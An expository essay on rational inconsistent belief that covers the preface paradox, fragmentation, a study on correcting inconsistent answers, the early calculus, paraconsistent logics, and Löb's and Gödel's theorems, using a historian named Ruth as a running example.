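The philosopher Martin Smith thinks that knowing about an error does make a difference, and supports this with a legal analogy. During a riot, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop, and records show that exactly one of them paid. Each person is 99 per cent likely to be a thief, but a court that convicted all 100 would knowingly convict an innocent person. Smith considers this close to deliberately framing someone. Littlejohn replies that knowing that a particular defendant is innocent is different from knowing only that one of them is. With beliefs, he argues, one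 should ask of each report separately whether believing it is better than suspending judgement.

The analogy is also weaker for beliefs than for convictions. A wrongful conviction harms a person who has a complaint against the court, but a false belief about the mill wrongs nobody in this way. Another reason not to convict the people who took televisions may be that the evidence against each of them is purely statistical. Littlejohn argues that such evidence does not support full belief, however high the probability.

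He illustrates this with a prison yard where all but one of the prisoners have attacked a guard. If Uncle Vic was in the yard, he may be extremely likely to have taken part, but it would not be reasonable to blame him on that basis alone. Blaming him could be reasonable if Aunt Agnes wrote that she saw him do it, even though her letter might make his guilt less probable than the statistic does. If this is right, the threshold account is wrong and nobody should fully believe that a lottery ticket will lose. The preface paradox would remain, because Ruth's evidence for each claim is a document rather than a statistic. On Littlejohn's view, she can even know most of the claims in her book.

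### Credences without full belief

Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem by holding that epistemology does not need full belief. Ruth's credences of 0.99 in each claim and about 0.95 in the preface sentence are coherent, so on his view her state of mind is consistent. Christensen keeps full belief but thinks the logical requirements on a rational agent apply to the agent's credences.

One reason not to replace full beliefs with credences is that people's emotions seem to depend on full belief. Littlejohn observes that someone who merely thinks it likely that a relative has died fears it but does not yet grieve, because grief requires believing that the relative is dead. If Littlejohn is right, credences cannot fully replace beliefs, and we still need to explain which inconsistent beliefs are rational.

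Talbott objects that the paradox also affects credences. Psychologists have found that even people trained in statistics often have incoherent credences in simple cases. A psychologist who accepted this evidence but insisted that his own credences were perfectly coherent would be as overconfident as an author who claimed to have made no mistakes. An ideal agent's credences would be coherent, so Christensen's ideal does not explain what is wrong with the psychologist's confidence.

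The problem is worse in mathematics, the subject of Wilder's book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who has to pick 100 logical truths from a list of logical truths and contradictions. He believes each of his answers, but he also believes that at least one is wrong, and his modesty is as reasonable as Ruth's. If one is wrong, he believes a contradiction. If none is wrong, his modest belief denies a logical truth, so it is a contradiction. Kyburg's distinction between inconsistent beliefs and belief in a contradiction therefore does not help him. If his answers are all correct, he also cannot give the modest belief a positive credence and remain coherent, because coherent credences must assign 1 to every logical truth.

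### Modesty about everything one believes

Williams argues that philosophers long overlooked a flaw in Makinson's original example. "There is an error in this book" is consistent with all the claims Ruth remembers making, because the book might contain another claim that she has forgotten. She could instead write out the negation of the conjunction of all 300 claims, but her preface would then be longer than the book. Nobody could hold such a long sentence in mind, and Williams thinks a person can believe only what she can think.

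He repairs the example with a pub quiz. You have memorised the capitals of 196 countries, and you believe each of your answers. But whenever you have checked your list, you have found at least one mistake, so after giving your answers you add, "at least one of these statements is wrong". You do not have to think of all 196 answers at once, because "these" refers to the ones you have just given, but your beliefs are still inconsistent.

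Olin objects that in such cases justified inconsistent beliefs lead to justified contradictory ones. If you may combine your beliefs (agglomeration) and draw conclusions from them, you can infer from the other 195 answers and your admission of a mistake that Kabul is not the capital of Afghanistan. You would then be justified in believing both that it is and that it is not. Williams could reply by giving up agglomeration, but he prefers an example that does not require him to.

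In this example, which Williams calls Modesty, you believe that your beliefs, excluding this one, contain at least one falsehood. You have excellent evidence for this, because every large set of beliefs you have held in the past has turned out to contain one. If the belief is true, at least one of your other beliefs is false, so your beliefs as a whole are inconsistent. To derive a contradictory pair, you would have to list all your other beliefs, leave out one, and see that the rest imply its negation. No human being can do this, because people are unaware of many of their beliefs and listing them would create new ones. Williams concludes that rationality can require people to hold beliefs they recognise as inconsistent.

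He more tentatively defends a second version, in which you believe that at least one of your beliefs, including this one, is false. If this belief were false, all your beliefs would be true, including this one, which is impossible. So if you hold the belief, it must be true.

Modesty is a good answer to Olin for human beings, but it depends on their being unable to list all their beliefs. A reasoner who could list all of hers would face the same objection as the quiz player, and would have to reject agglomeration or give something up. Williams accepts this restriction, since he says that his conclusion is about people and not about perfectly logical thinkers. The example also shows less about Ruth's book than it might seem to, because she can list its 300 claims and so still needs a reason not to combine them.

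### Why Ruth cannot infer everything

Ruth's inconsistent beliefs don't justify her in inferring that the moon is a lantern, even though a contradiction implies every sentence in classical logic. None of her 301 beliefs is a contradiction on its own, so she would have to use all of them as premises in one argument to draw that conclusion from their inconsistency. The probability calculus shows why such an argument gives her no reason to believe its conclusion.

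If a conclusion follows from its premises, it can be false only if at least one of them is false. Its probability of being false is therefore no greater than the sum of theirs. A conclusion from two premises, each with a credence of 0.99, has a probability of at least 0.98. The argument about the moon has 301 premises, whose probabilities of being false add up to about 3.05. Since no probability is greater than 1, this sum puts no limit on how unlikely the conclusion may be, so the argument gives Ruth no reason to believe its conclusion even though it is valid.

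Argument by reductio, which refutes a claim by deriving a contradiction from it, needs a similar defence. Olin objects that if inconsistent beliefs can be rational, someone could accept that a reductio is valid and keep their beliefs unchanged. Peter Klein, who defended inconsistent beliefs in *The Virtues of Inconsistency* (1985), acknowledged this problem. Williams replies that most reductios end in an explicit contradiction, which is still irrational to believe. But Ruth could also derive an explicit contradiction from her 301 beliefs if she were allowed to combine them, so the number of premises must also matter.

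Suppose a reader suggests that Hale rebuilt the mill after the fire. Ruth believes that Hale died in 1869 and that the fire was in 1871, so the suggestion contradicts her beliefs. If she has a credence of 0.99 in each date, her credence in the suggestion can be no higher than 0.02, so the reductio gives her good reason to reject it. She could also use the preface sentence and 299 of her claims to "refute" the remaining one, but this would give her no reason to reject it, because those premises are very unlikely to be true together.

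This also explains why philosophers try to solve paradoxes rather than tolerate the inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that inconsistency is bearable in a large set of beliefs but not in a small one. As with the three sentences about Ann, if a person's credences are coherent, the probabilities they assign to each member of an inconsistent set being false must add up to at least 1. The four claims about justification therefore cannot all have credences above 0.75. With a belief threshold of 0.95, a person with coherent credences can believe every member of an inconsistent set only if it has at least 20 members.

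Ruth's three original beliefs about Hale could not all be true, so she should have given at least one of them a credence of no more than two thirds. She was right to look for the mistake in the date of the deed. Even if she had not found it, she would have had to stop fully believing at least one of the three.

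## Keeping a belief that one cannot reconcile with the rest

Ruth held her three incompatible beliefs about Hale for a long time before she noticed the conflict. She also still believes that fire destroyed the mill in 1871 and that the mill paid full wages in 1873, though she cannot say how both could be true. To judge her, we need to know how people come to hold conflicting beliefs without noticing, and what they should do when they notice a conflict but cannot resolve it.

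### How conflicts go unnoticed

The philosopher David Lewis used to believe three things about Princeton, where he taught: that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the first two beliefs implied that the street and the railway were at least 50 degrees apart. In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis (1982) explains that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. The belief about the street's direction was in one fragment, the belief about the railway's was in another, and the belief that they were roughly parallel was in both. Each fragment was consistent, and he never used all three beliefs at once. When he put them together, he came to believe that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast-southwest.

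Philosophers call this account fragmentation. Robert Stalnaker used it in 1984 to help explain why people do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. He suggested that the premises may be in different fragments. According to *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, Elga and Rayo have developed this into the view that an agent has access to different information under different conditions. For example, Ruth may be unable to name the mill's first engineer when asked, yet recognise the name at once on hearing it.

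Cherniak gives an example from the history of medicine. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause bare spots in cultures of bacteria. They also knew that a bare spot means no bacteria are growing there. Yet they did not consider that moulds might release a substance that stops bacteria growing. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact under laboratory contamination and the second under microbiological theory. They missed an inference, but people could miss an inconsistency in the same way. On the standard psychological model he describes, a person can think about only around six items at once, and can compare two beliefs only while thinking about both.

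Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that philosophers who talk about fragments are usually not referring to anything psychological. This is a serious worry if the only evidence that two beliefs are in different fragments is that somebody failed to combine them, because the fragments are then just another description of the failure. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, defends fragmentation as a research programme, but agrees that it is still unclear how to build such models and how to judge whether a person with fragmented beliefs is rational.

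### Whether fragmentation solves the preface paradox

Fragmentation offers a possible solution to the preface paradox. The argument assumes that the requirement to be consistent applies only to people whose beliefs form a single system that guides everything they do. If Ruth's beliefs do not form such a system, the requirement does not apply to her, so she does not violate it. If they do, she can bring all 300 claims to mind along with her evidence for each, and, according to the argument, she then has no good reason to write that one of them is false.

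The first half of this argument fails because sentences that cannot all be true are inconsistent whether or not any rule forbids believing them. Similarly, an ambulance driver who is exempt from the speed limit can still exceed it. Ruth's 301 beliefs are inconsistent however her memory divides them, because they cannot all be true. Lewis called his own beliefs about Princeton inconsistent even though each fragment was consistent. If the argument worked, Ruth's three beliefs about Hale would also have been consistent while she kept them in separate compartments.

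A defender could make the weaker claim that rationality only requires each fragment to be consistent. Nobody can think of 300 claims at once, so perhaps no fragment contains all of them together with the preface sentence. But Ruth can think about the claims in her book as a set, without thinking of each one, and she knows that they and the preface sentence cannot all be true. Because she has noticed the inconsistency, fragmentation cannot explain it as an oversight.

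The second half fails because a perfect memory would not make Ruth's sources accurate. However well she remembers the documents, she should still be about 95 per cent confident that the book contains a mistake. Readers found mistakes in all her earlier books, so her doubt does not rest on a remote possibility and need not lead to scepticism. You can still know that there is furniture in the room you just left, even though a thief might have emptied it.

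### Whether people correct inconsistencies they can see

In 2023, the psychologists Joseph Sommer, Julien Musolino and Pernille Hemmer argued that inconsistent beliefs need no special explanation, because nobody can check all their beliefs and we should expect some to conflict. They thought that any consistency people do achieve needs explaining, and suggested that people check and correct only the beliefs that are accessible in memory at the same time.

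Sommer and Lombrozo tested this proposal in *Do Whales Have Hair?* (2025). They observe that it is surprisingly hard to show that somebody holds inconsistent beliefs at the same time. People asked twice what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States give different answers, but these are guesses. Researchers had also found that people who agreed more that Princess Diana was murdered tended to agree more that she faked her death, but later work found that this pattern came almost entirely from people who rejected both theories.

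In the first experiment, 500 American adults each answered one of four sets of three questions. One set was:

1. Do whales have hair?
2. Are whales mammals?
3. Do all mammals have hair?

Half the design used this order, so people answered the question about whales' hair before anything reminded them of the relevant facts. The other half reversed the order. Participants could answer "I don't know", and the researchers counted anyone who did so as consistent. They then showed participants all three questions with their answers and asked whether they wanted to change any.

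In the order shown above, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the reverse order. Participants with inconsistent answers were much more likely to want to change one. Of the 83 people who made a change, about 70% changed an answer that contributed to an inconsistency. That figure is not very impressive, because even a random choice would count for someone who says that whales are mammals, that whales have no hair and that all mammals have hair. Changing any of the three answers would remove the conflict.

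These results might only show that people interpreted a question differently after reading the others. To test this, Sommer and Lombrozo ran a second experiment with 274 people, who each answered a set of the original kind and a set designed to be ambiguous. In one ambiguous set, participants said whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks lay eggs, and whether male ducks are ducks. Someone who answers "yes, no, yes" probably took the first question to be about species of duck, and has no inconsistent beliefs. The researchers asked participants whether the problem was in their answers or in how they had interpreted the questions.

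| | Original sets | Ambiguous sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gave inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Of these, blamed their own answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of these, blamed their interpretation | 56% | 87% |

The large difference in the second row suggests that the original sets revealed some inconsistent beliefs. By the strictest measure, 8% of all participants gave inconsistent answers, wanted to change one, and said that the original answer was wrong. Sommer and Lombrozo consider this a very conservative estimate. They also doubt that fragmentation explains the results, because three questions about whales and mammals seem to belong to one topic. They add that fragmentation would not explain anything if each belief were a separate fragment.

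The experiments support the view that people often correct inconsistencies once they see them, but the only cases tested were ones where this is easy. A participant could change her mind about whales without giving up anything else she believed. Participants who kept their answers could choose from several replies, including that the answers seemed inconsistent but they were not sure what to do about it. That reply is much closer to Ruth's position, but the researchers counted it together with other replies in which participants blamed their own answers.

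### Failing to reconcile two beliefs and deriving a contradiction

Ruth cannot derive a contradiction from her beliefs about the fire and the wages. If she says, "I see no way these can both be true," she means that she has looked for a way and found none, but she may have missed one. If she had derived a contradiction, and the proof contained no mistake, no discovery in the archives could make all its premises true.

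Failing to find an explanation of how two beliefs fit together is still evidence that there isn't one. Ruth's beliefs can both be true only if there is such an explanation (a quick rebuilding, for example), so her credence that both are true should be no higher than her credence that an explanation exists. By the laws of probability, her credences in the two beliefs can therefore add up to no more than 1 plus her credence that an explanation exists. If full belief requires a credence of 0.95, she can fully believe both only if she is at least 90 per cent confident that there is an explanation.

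Suppose she was exactly that confident before she started looking. If a search like hers finds an existing explanation half the time, then finding nothing should lower her confidence to about 0.82, and her credences in the two beliefs cannot both be above 0.91. If such a search succeeds nine times out of ten, her confidence should fall to about 0.47, and the two credences cannot both be above 0.74. So it matters where she looked. She has a strong reason to doubt one of her beliefs if the town's building records are complete and show no work on the mill in 1872, but hardly any reason if a flood destroyed the records.

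### The early calculus

Mathematicians faced a similar problem for well over a century. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed the calculus in the late seventeenth century, using quantities so small that one could neglect them. To find the slope of the curve y = x² at a point, a mathematician would increase x by a tiny amount o and reason as follows:

1. The value of y rises from x² to (x + o)², which is an increase of 2xo + o².
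2. Dividing this by o gives 2x + o.
3. Since o is negligible, the slope is 2x.

Step 2 divides by o, so o cannot be zero, but step 3 seems to treat o as zero, since otherwise the slope would not be exactly 2x. In *The Analyst* (1734), the philosopher George Berkeley objected that mathematicians could not assume both.

Anyone who believed that o both was and was not zero could prove that 1 = 0. Because o is not zero, multiplying it by 1/o gives 1, but because o is zero, the same multiplication gives 0. Mathematicians did not derive this because they divided by o first, dropped it at the end, and did not divide by it again. The philosophers Bryson Brown and Graham Priest model this procedure with two groups of assumptions. In the first, o is not zero, and mathematicians can derive 2x + o. They then carry only this result to the second group, in which o is zero. These groups are like Lewis's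 fragments, except that the user deliberately controls what passes between them.

It is debatable whether this was a recognised inconsistency. Leibniz sometimes described infinitely small quantities as useful fictions, and Newton spoke of the ratio two quantities have as they vanish. Neither had to claim that o was literally zero, although Berkeley was right that they had not clearly explained what step 3 meant. Their position was therefore closer to Ruth's on the fire and the ledger than to hers on the dates about Hale.

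They had good reason to keep using the method because they could check its results. At x = 3, the method gives a slope of 6. Between x = 3 and x = 3.001, the curve rises by 0.006001, so the average slope is 6.001, and the average gets closer to 6 over shorter intervals. Even Berkeley accepted that the results were correct, and suggested that the method contained two errors that cancelled out. Giving up the method would also have meant giving up much of the new physics.

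In the nineteenth century, Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass removed the conflict by changing step 3. On their account, o never becomes zero, and the slope is the number that 2x + o approaches as o gets closer to zero. In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson developed a theory that includes infinitely small numbers and showed that it is consistent if ordinary mathematics is. In his theory, step 3 rounds 2x + o to the nearest ordinary number.

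The calculus is a favourable example because mathematicians eventually found a way to keep nearly all of it. Physicists later gave up Bohr's electron orbits, although his theory was useful in the meantime. One can use either the calculus or Bohr's theory without fully believing it, so the success of the calculus is better evidence for continuing to work with unreconciled ideas than for fully believing them.

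### Four ways to respond

Ruth could drop whichever belief has less support. If the newspaper was published in another town and relied on rumours, while a clerk at the mill filled in the ledger every week, she should give up the belief about the fire. But if the two sources were equally good, she would have to choose arbitrarily.

She could also suspend judgement on both. This would be safe, but if the owner did rebuild, she would lose two true beliefs. Or she could lower her confidence in both to whatever her evidence supports, as in the calculation above. She would then also need to reconsider everything she had inferred from them.

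Finally, she could keep both beliefs and avoid using them together. Her chapter on fires would rely on the newspaper and her chapter on wages on the ledger. She would not conclude that the owner had enough money to rebuild within two years, because that inference depends on both beliefs. She should also tell her readers about the conflict, since otherwise they might combine the two chapters.

Keeping both beliefs unreconciled stops working if a decision depends on both. Suppose the town council asks whether the mill's walls are older than 1871. If fire destroyed the mill, they are probably not. If the mill was working in 1873 and nobody rebuilt it, they probably are. Ruth has to decide how likely each possibility is, because she cannot answer by using one source on some days and the other on others.

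Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, similarly argues that some inconsistencies need resolving before a person can make a decision, while others are not worth the effort. If you pick up inconsistent beliefs about welding from a lecture and will never think about welding again, you can leave them unresolved.

### Harman's case for keeping both

Gilbert Harman (1984) argues in *Logic and Reasoning* that it can be rational to keep beliefs even after deriving a contradiction from them. He accepts "Avoid inconsistency!" as a rule that holds only other things being equal. A person who discovers an inconsistency may see no easy way to remove it, and may lack the time or ability to work out the best response. She should then sometimes accept the contradiction for the time being and try to isolate it.

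This follows from his account of what reasoning is for. In his view, people should try to make their beliefs more coherent, so that they explain more. They should also be conservative, changing their beliefs only when they have a positive reason to, and then only as much as necessary. Inconsistency is an extreme kind of incoherence, so there is always a reason to remove it. But if removing it would require giving up too many other beliefs, conservatism can outweigh coherence.

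Harman's *Change in View* (1986) applies this to the liar paradox, which is about the sentence "This sentence is not true." Most people accept that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it says. Applied to the liar sentence, this principle implies that the sentence is true if and only if it is not true, which is a contradiction. Logicians disagree about how to solve the paradox, and most people could not evaluate their solutions. Yet we use the principle all the time. If Ruth says that the railway came in 1850 and we learn that what she said is true, we conclude that the railway came in 1850. Harman thinks an ordinary person should keep the principle, admit that it leads to a contradiction, and avoid exploiting that contradiction in her reasoning.

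This seems like good advice, but someone who follows it may not have inconsistent beliefs. If she refuses to apply the principle to the liar sentence, perhaps she believes only that it holds for ordinary sentences, which is consistent. Harman could reply that she still accepts the principle when somebody states it without exceptions, and that she could not say exactly which sentences are exceptions. The disagreement then depends on whether a person believes what she would assent to or what she is willing to reason from.

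Harman's argument is also a weak excuse for Ruth to keep all three of her beliefs about Hale. His exception applies when a belief supports so much else that giving it up would do more damage than the contradiction does. Ruth could suspend judgement about the date of the deed in a moment and lose very little.

### Logics that contain a contradiction

Anyone who follows Harman's advice needs to know which inferences are safe. One answer comes from paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. In Graham Priest's logic LP, for example, a sentence can be true only, false only, or both, and a sentence that is both counts as true. Negation reverses truth and falsity, so if A is both, "not A" is both too. An "or" sentence is true if at least one side is true. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are true.

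Suppose A is both true and false, and B is false only. Then A and "not A" are both true, but B is not, so B does not follow from them. "A or B" is also true, because A is, so B does not follow from "A or B" and "not A" either. William of Soissons used that inference as the final step in his proof that a contradiction implies everything, so LP blocks the proof. Losing the inference is a serious drawback, because people use it constantly. For example, if we know that Ann is at the concert or the museum, and that she is not at the museum, we infer that she is at the concert. Someone using LP could rely on that inference only if she had reason to think that no sentence involved was both true and false.

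Priest thinks that some sentences, such as the liar, might really be both true and false. Lewis replies that nothing could be, though he admits that he cannot defend this to someone who doubts it. He suggests a different use for LP, which is reasoning with sentences that may be ambiguous. Suppose the town had two mills, and Ruth's notes call each of them "the mill". One burned down in 1871 and the other did not, so "the mill was standing in 1872" is true on one reading and false on the other. She might then argue:

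- The mill was standing in 1872, or the railway never came.
- The mill was not standing in 1872.
- Therefore, the railway never came.

Each premise is true on some reading, but the conclusion is false. The argument is invalid in LP, so reasoning in LP could protect Ruth from mistakes until she works out which mill each note refers to.

Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom take a different approach in *The Logic of Inconsistency* (1979). They keep the classical rules for ordinary possible worlds but allow several worlds to be combined. A sentence is true in the combination if it is true in at least one world. If Hale died in 1869 in one world but not in another, then "Hale died in 1869" and "Hale did not die in 1869" are both true in the combination. But the sentence that joins them with "and" is not true in any world, so it is not true in the combination, and nobody can use it to derive every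 other sentence.

The drawback here is that two sentences can both be true without their conjunction being true. Lewis accepts the same consequence for fragmented beliefs, and warns that an inference from two or more premises may fail if the premises come from different fragments. An inference from a single premise is safe. The restriction is limited, because anything on which all the worlds agree can be combined with anything else. If the railway came in 1850 in both worlds, Ruth can still combine that with either claim about Hale's death.

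Lewis also considers a more cautious rule, on which we count a sentence as true only if every fragment supports it. Ruth originally believed that Hale died in 1869, that he signed the deed in person, and that the signing was in 1870. Suppose we divide these beliefs into the three possible pairs, each of which is consistent. Under the first rule, she may assert each belief, since it is in at least one pair, but she may also assert its negation, since the other two beliefs imply it. Under the cautious rule, she suspends judgement on each belief, but she may still say that at least two of the three are true.

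### Whether a recognised contradiction must always go

Many theories of belief change require agents to avoid inconsistency at all costs, and Peter Gärdenfors called inconsistent belief systems an "epistemic hell". These theories usually assume that beliefs are closed under classical logic, so their case against inconsistency does not apply directly to bounded reasoners, whose beliefs are not. Isaac Levi argued that inconsistency is sometimes unavoidable. For example, someone who trusts her eyesight may see something that contradicts what she already believes. She did nothing wrong by making the observation, though she can then try to remove the inconsistency.

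Another argument is that a person who sees a contradiction between two of her beliefs, and feels no pressure to change either, probably does not hold both. This seems right, but it does not show that anyone who sees such a contradiction must change one of the beliefs immediately. She may keep both for now and be ready to give up whichever turns out to have less support.

A better argument comes from probability. If full belief requires a high credence, then, as with the beliefs about Hale, coherent credences in a small inconsistent set cannot all be high enough. Harman doubts that people can reason with probabilities except in special cases, but this case needs no difficult calculation. So when a contradiction involves only two or three beliefs, a person should normally stop fully believing at least one of them, even if she keeps using them all as working assumptions.

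Consistency may not matter in itself. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?*, Kolodny (2008) rejects what he calls the "Myth of Formal Coherence", the idea that some requirements demand only that our beliefs and intentions be formally coherent. According to Daoust (2020), Kolodny holds that there is no reason to be consistent and that what matters for belief is acquiring true beliefs. Daoust contrasts him with philosophers such as John Broome, who are convinced that people ought to be consistent but cannot find a satisfactory argument for this.

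On a view like Kolodny's, Ruth's mistake about Hale was that she believed something her total evidence did not support. This explains why it would have been no improvement for her to keep the incorrect date of the deed and stop believing that Hale died in 1869. She would have removed the contradiction but lost a true belief. Pinto also thinks inconsistency is a fault mainly because it means having at least one false belief. He argues that this fault need not be serious, and that knowingly keeping inconsistent beliefs is sometimes best for someone who wants the truth.

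One might object that we can criticise a person for believing both p and "not p" without knowing what her evidence is. Kolodny could answer that we know in advance her evidence cannot support both, because evidence for one is evidence against the other.

Johnston questions whether we can always compare evidence in this way. In an example she takes from Berislav Marušić, a smoker has just resolved, for the fourth time, to stop. The smoker's record suggests that she will smoke again. But whether she does is also up to her, and her decision gives her a different kind of reason to believe that she will not. If neither reason outweighs the other, it might seem rational for her to believe both that she will smoke again and that she will not. But she does not have to fully believe either. She can take her record seriously by throwing away the cigarettes in the house, and still try to stop.

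## Why a consistent reasoner cannot prove its own consistency

Ruth has too little time and memory to show that all her beliefs are consistent. Even without these limits, a consistent reasoner that can do arithmetic and reason about its own proofs cannot prove its own consistency. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931).

### Turning proofs into numbers

The theorem is about formal theories. A formal theory is a set of axioms that a computer program could list, together with everything provable from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Some axioms give the rules for adding and multiplying. Others express induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

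PA is about numbers, not sentences, so it is not obvious how it could prove anything about itself. Gödel solved this by coding sentences as numbers. Suppose the symbol "0" has the number 1 and the symbol "=" has the number 2. The sentence "0 = 0" then corresponds to the sequence 1, 2, 1. Raising the first three primes to these powers and multiplying gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the sentence. A proof is a finite list of sentences, so it can have a code too. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that the details of the scheme do not matter as long as the coding is mechanical.

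Checking a proof is also mechanical, since each line must either be an axiom or follow from earlier lines. PA can therefore express the relation "n is the code of a proof of the sentence with code m". If n codes such a proof, PA proves that it does, and if not, PA proves that it does not. The provability predicate builds on this relation. Applied to a sentence A, it gives the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of A", abbreviated □A.

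Let ⊥ be a sentence that contradicts the laws of logic, such as "0 is not equal to 0". A theory T is inconsistent if and only if it proves ⊥. Con(T) is the sentence "not □⊥", which means that no number codes a proof of ⊥ in T. Con(T) is a sentence about numbers, so we can ask whether T proves it.

The answer depends on three facts about provability in PA, known as the derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first stated such conditions in a textbook of 1939, and Martin Löb later simplified them. With an arrow for "if … then", they are as follows, for any sentences A and B:

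1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. T proves □A → □□A.

The first condition holds because a proof of A has a code number, and T can prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of A. The second holds because a proof of "if A then B" followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B when B is added as the last line. Proving the third requires carrying out the argument for the first condition inside T, which takes about a dozen pages.

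None of these conditions lets a reasoner infer A from □A. That inference would be self-trust in the formal sense, which means accepting "if I can prove A, then A is true". Whittle (2017) observes in *Proving Unprovability* that one would expect an acceptable theory to prove every sentence of this form, because everything it proves should be true.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955, Löb showed that if a theory T proves "if p is provable in T, then p", then T proves p. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove this conditional for every p, because it would then prove contradictions.

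The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if L is provable, then p". L can refer to itself because sentences and formulas can be coded as numbers. Take any formula F(x) about a number x. Let D(x) state that F holds of the code of the sentence we get by putting the number x into the formula with code x. D has its own code, d. Putting d into D gives a sentence stating that F holds of the code of the sentence we get by putting d into the formula with code d. The formula with code d is D, so the sentence we have constructed states that F holds of its own code. This result is the diagonal lemma. To get L, let F(x) be "if the sentence with code x is provable, then p".

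Now assume that T proves □p → p. The proof has eleven lines:

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → p) | how we chose L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → p)) | line 1 and condition 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → p) | line 2 and condition 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □p) | line 3 and condition 2 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | condition 3 |
| 6 | □L → □p | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □p → p | the assumption |
| 8 | □L → p | lines 6 and 7 |
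| 9 | L | line 8 and how we chose L |
| 10 | □L | line 9 and condition 1 |
| 11 | p | lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines hold for any p and show only that if L is provable, then so is p. The assumption at line 7 turns this into "if L is provable, then p", which is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and p follows.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares this to a joke proof that Santa Claus exists. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose it is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. So if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". The step from "p is provable" to p is not automatic and needs the assumption at line 7, so the argument no longer works for every p.

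Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin had asked in 1952 about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Such a sentence is either true and provable or false and unprovable. T proves that if Henkin's sentence is provable, then it holds. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves the sentence, so it is true and provable.

The theorem is more troubling when p is false. If PA is consistent, it does not prove that 1 + 1 = 3, so by Löb's theorem it also does not prove "if PA proves that 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3". PA proves "if PA proves p, then p is true" only for sentences p that it already proves. This limit is also an obstacle for an agent that wants to justify trusting a successor that reasons the same way.

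### The second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's theorem is the special case of Löb's in which p is ⊥. Con(T) is the sentence "not □⊥", which is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, because "not X" is equivalent to "if X, then a contradiction". So if T proves Con(T), it also proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥. A theory that meets the derivability conditions and proves its own consistency is therefore inconsistent.

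Gödel's original argument uses a sentence G that is equivalent to "G is not provable". He had already shown that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove G. The proof of this can be carried out within PA, so PA proves that if PA is consistent, then G is not provable. If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove that G is not provable, and therefore G itself, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

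The theorem ended Hilbert's hope of showing that powerful theories are safe by proving their consistency in a much weaker theory that nobody doubts. Most of mathematics fits into ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove Con(ZFC), and neither can any weaker theory, because ZFC proves everything a weaker theory does.

### The same argument about belief

The logician Raymond Smullyan restated these results as puzzles about people who reason about their own beliefs, in *Forever Undecided* (1987). He replaced "T proves p" with "the reasoner believes p, or will believe it at some time". His type 4 reasoner meets four conditions:

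- She believes every tautology, meaning every sentence that is true in all rows of its truth table. If she believes p and believes "if p then q", she believes q.
- She believes that her beliefs work this way: if she ever believes p and "if p then q", she will believe q.
- If she believes p, she believes that she believes p.
- She believes that if she ever believes p, she will believe that she believes p.

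A type 1 reasoner meets only the first condition, a type 2 reasoner meets the first two, and a type 3 reasoner meets the first three. The second, third and fourth conditions correspond to the second, first and third derivability conditions, respectively. No type 5 is needed, because a type 4 reasoner already believes that she is of type 4.

A type 4 reasoner can sometimes believe in her own consistency without harm. She gets into trouble if she also believes a sentence of the form "p is true if and only if I will never believe p". Smullyan provides one by sending her to an island where knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and every inhabitant is a knight or a knave. An islander tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If she accepts the rules of the island, she believes that he is a knight if and only if she will never believe that he is. Suppose she also believes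 that she is, and always will be, consistent. She can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he told me, which is that I do not believe he is a knight.
2. I will also believe that I do believe it, because I am aware of my own beliefs.
3. My beliefs would then be inconsistent. But I am always consistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight.
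4. That is what he told me, so he is a knight.

She now believes that he is a knight, and she believes that she believes it. But at step 3 she concluded that she would never believe he is a knight, so her beliefs are inconsistent.

Step 3 depended on her belief in her own consistency. Without it, she could have concluded only that she would become inconsistent if she ever believed the islander was a knight. A weaker belief would have had the same effect, namely that she will never believe something while also believing that she does not believe it.

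A version of this story illustrates Löb's theorem. A reasoner's doctor tells him that a cure will work if he believes it will. He trusts the doctor but has no evidence that he will ever believe in the cure. Then an islander says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." The reasoner works out that if he believes the islander is a knight, he will believe what the islander said, and so he will believe that the cure will work. According to the doctor, the cure will then work. The islander's statement is therefore true, which means he is a knight. Now that the reasoner believes this, he concludes that the cure will work, and it will if the doctor was right.

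A visitor can reject both arguments by doubting the rules of the island, as Smullyan recommends. This doesn't work in arithmetic, because the diagonal lemma guarantees a sentence that plays the same role as the islander's statement.

### Trusting a theory and trusting everything one accepts

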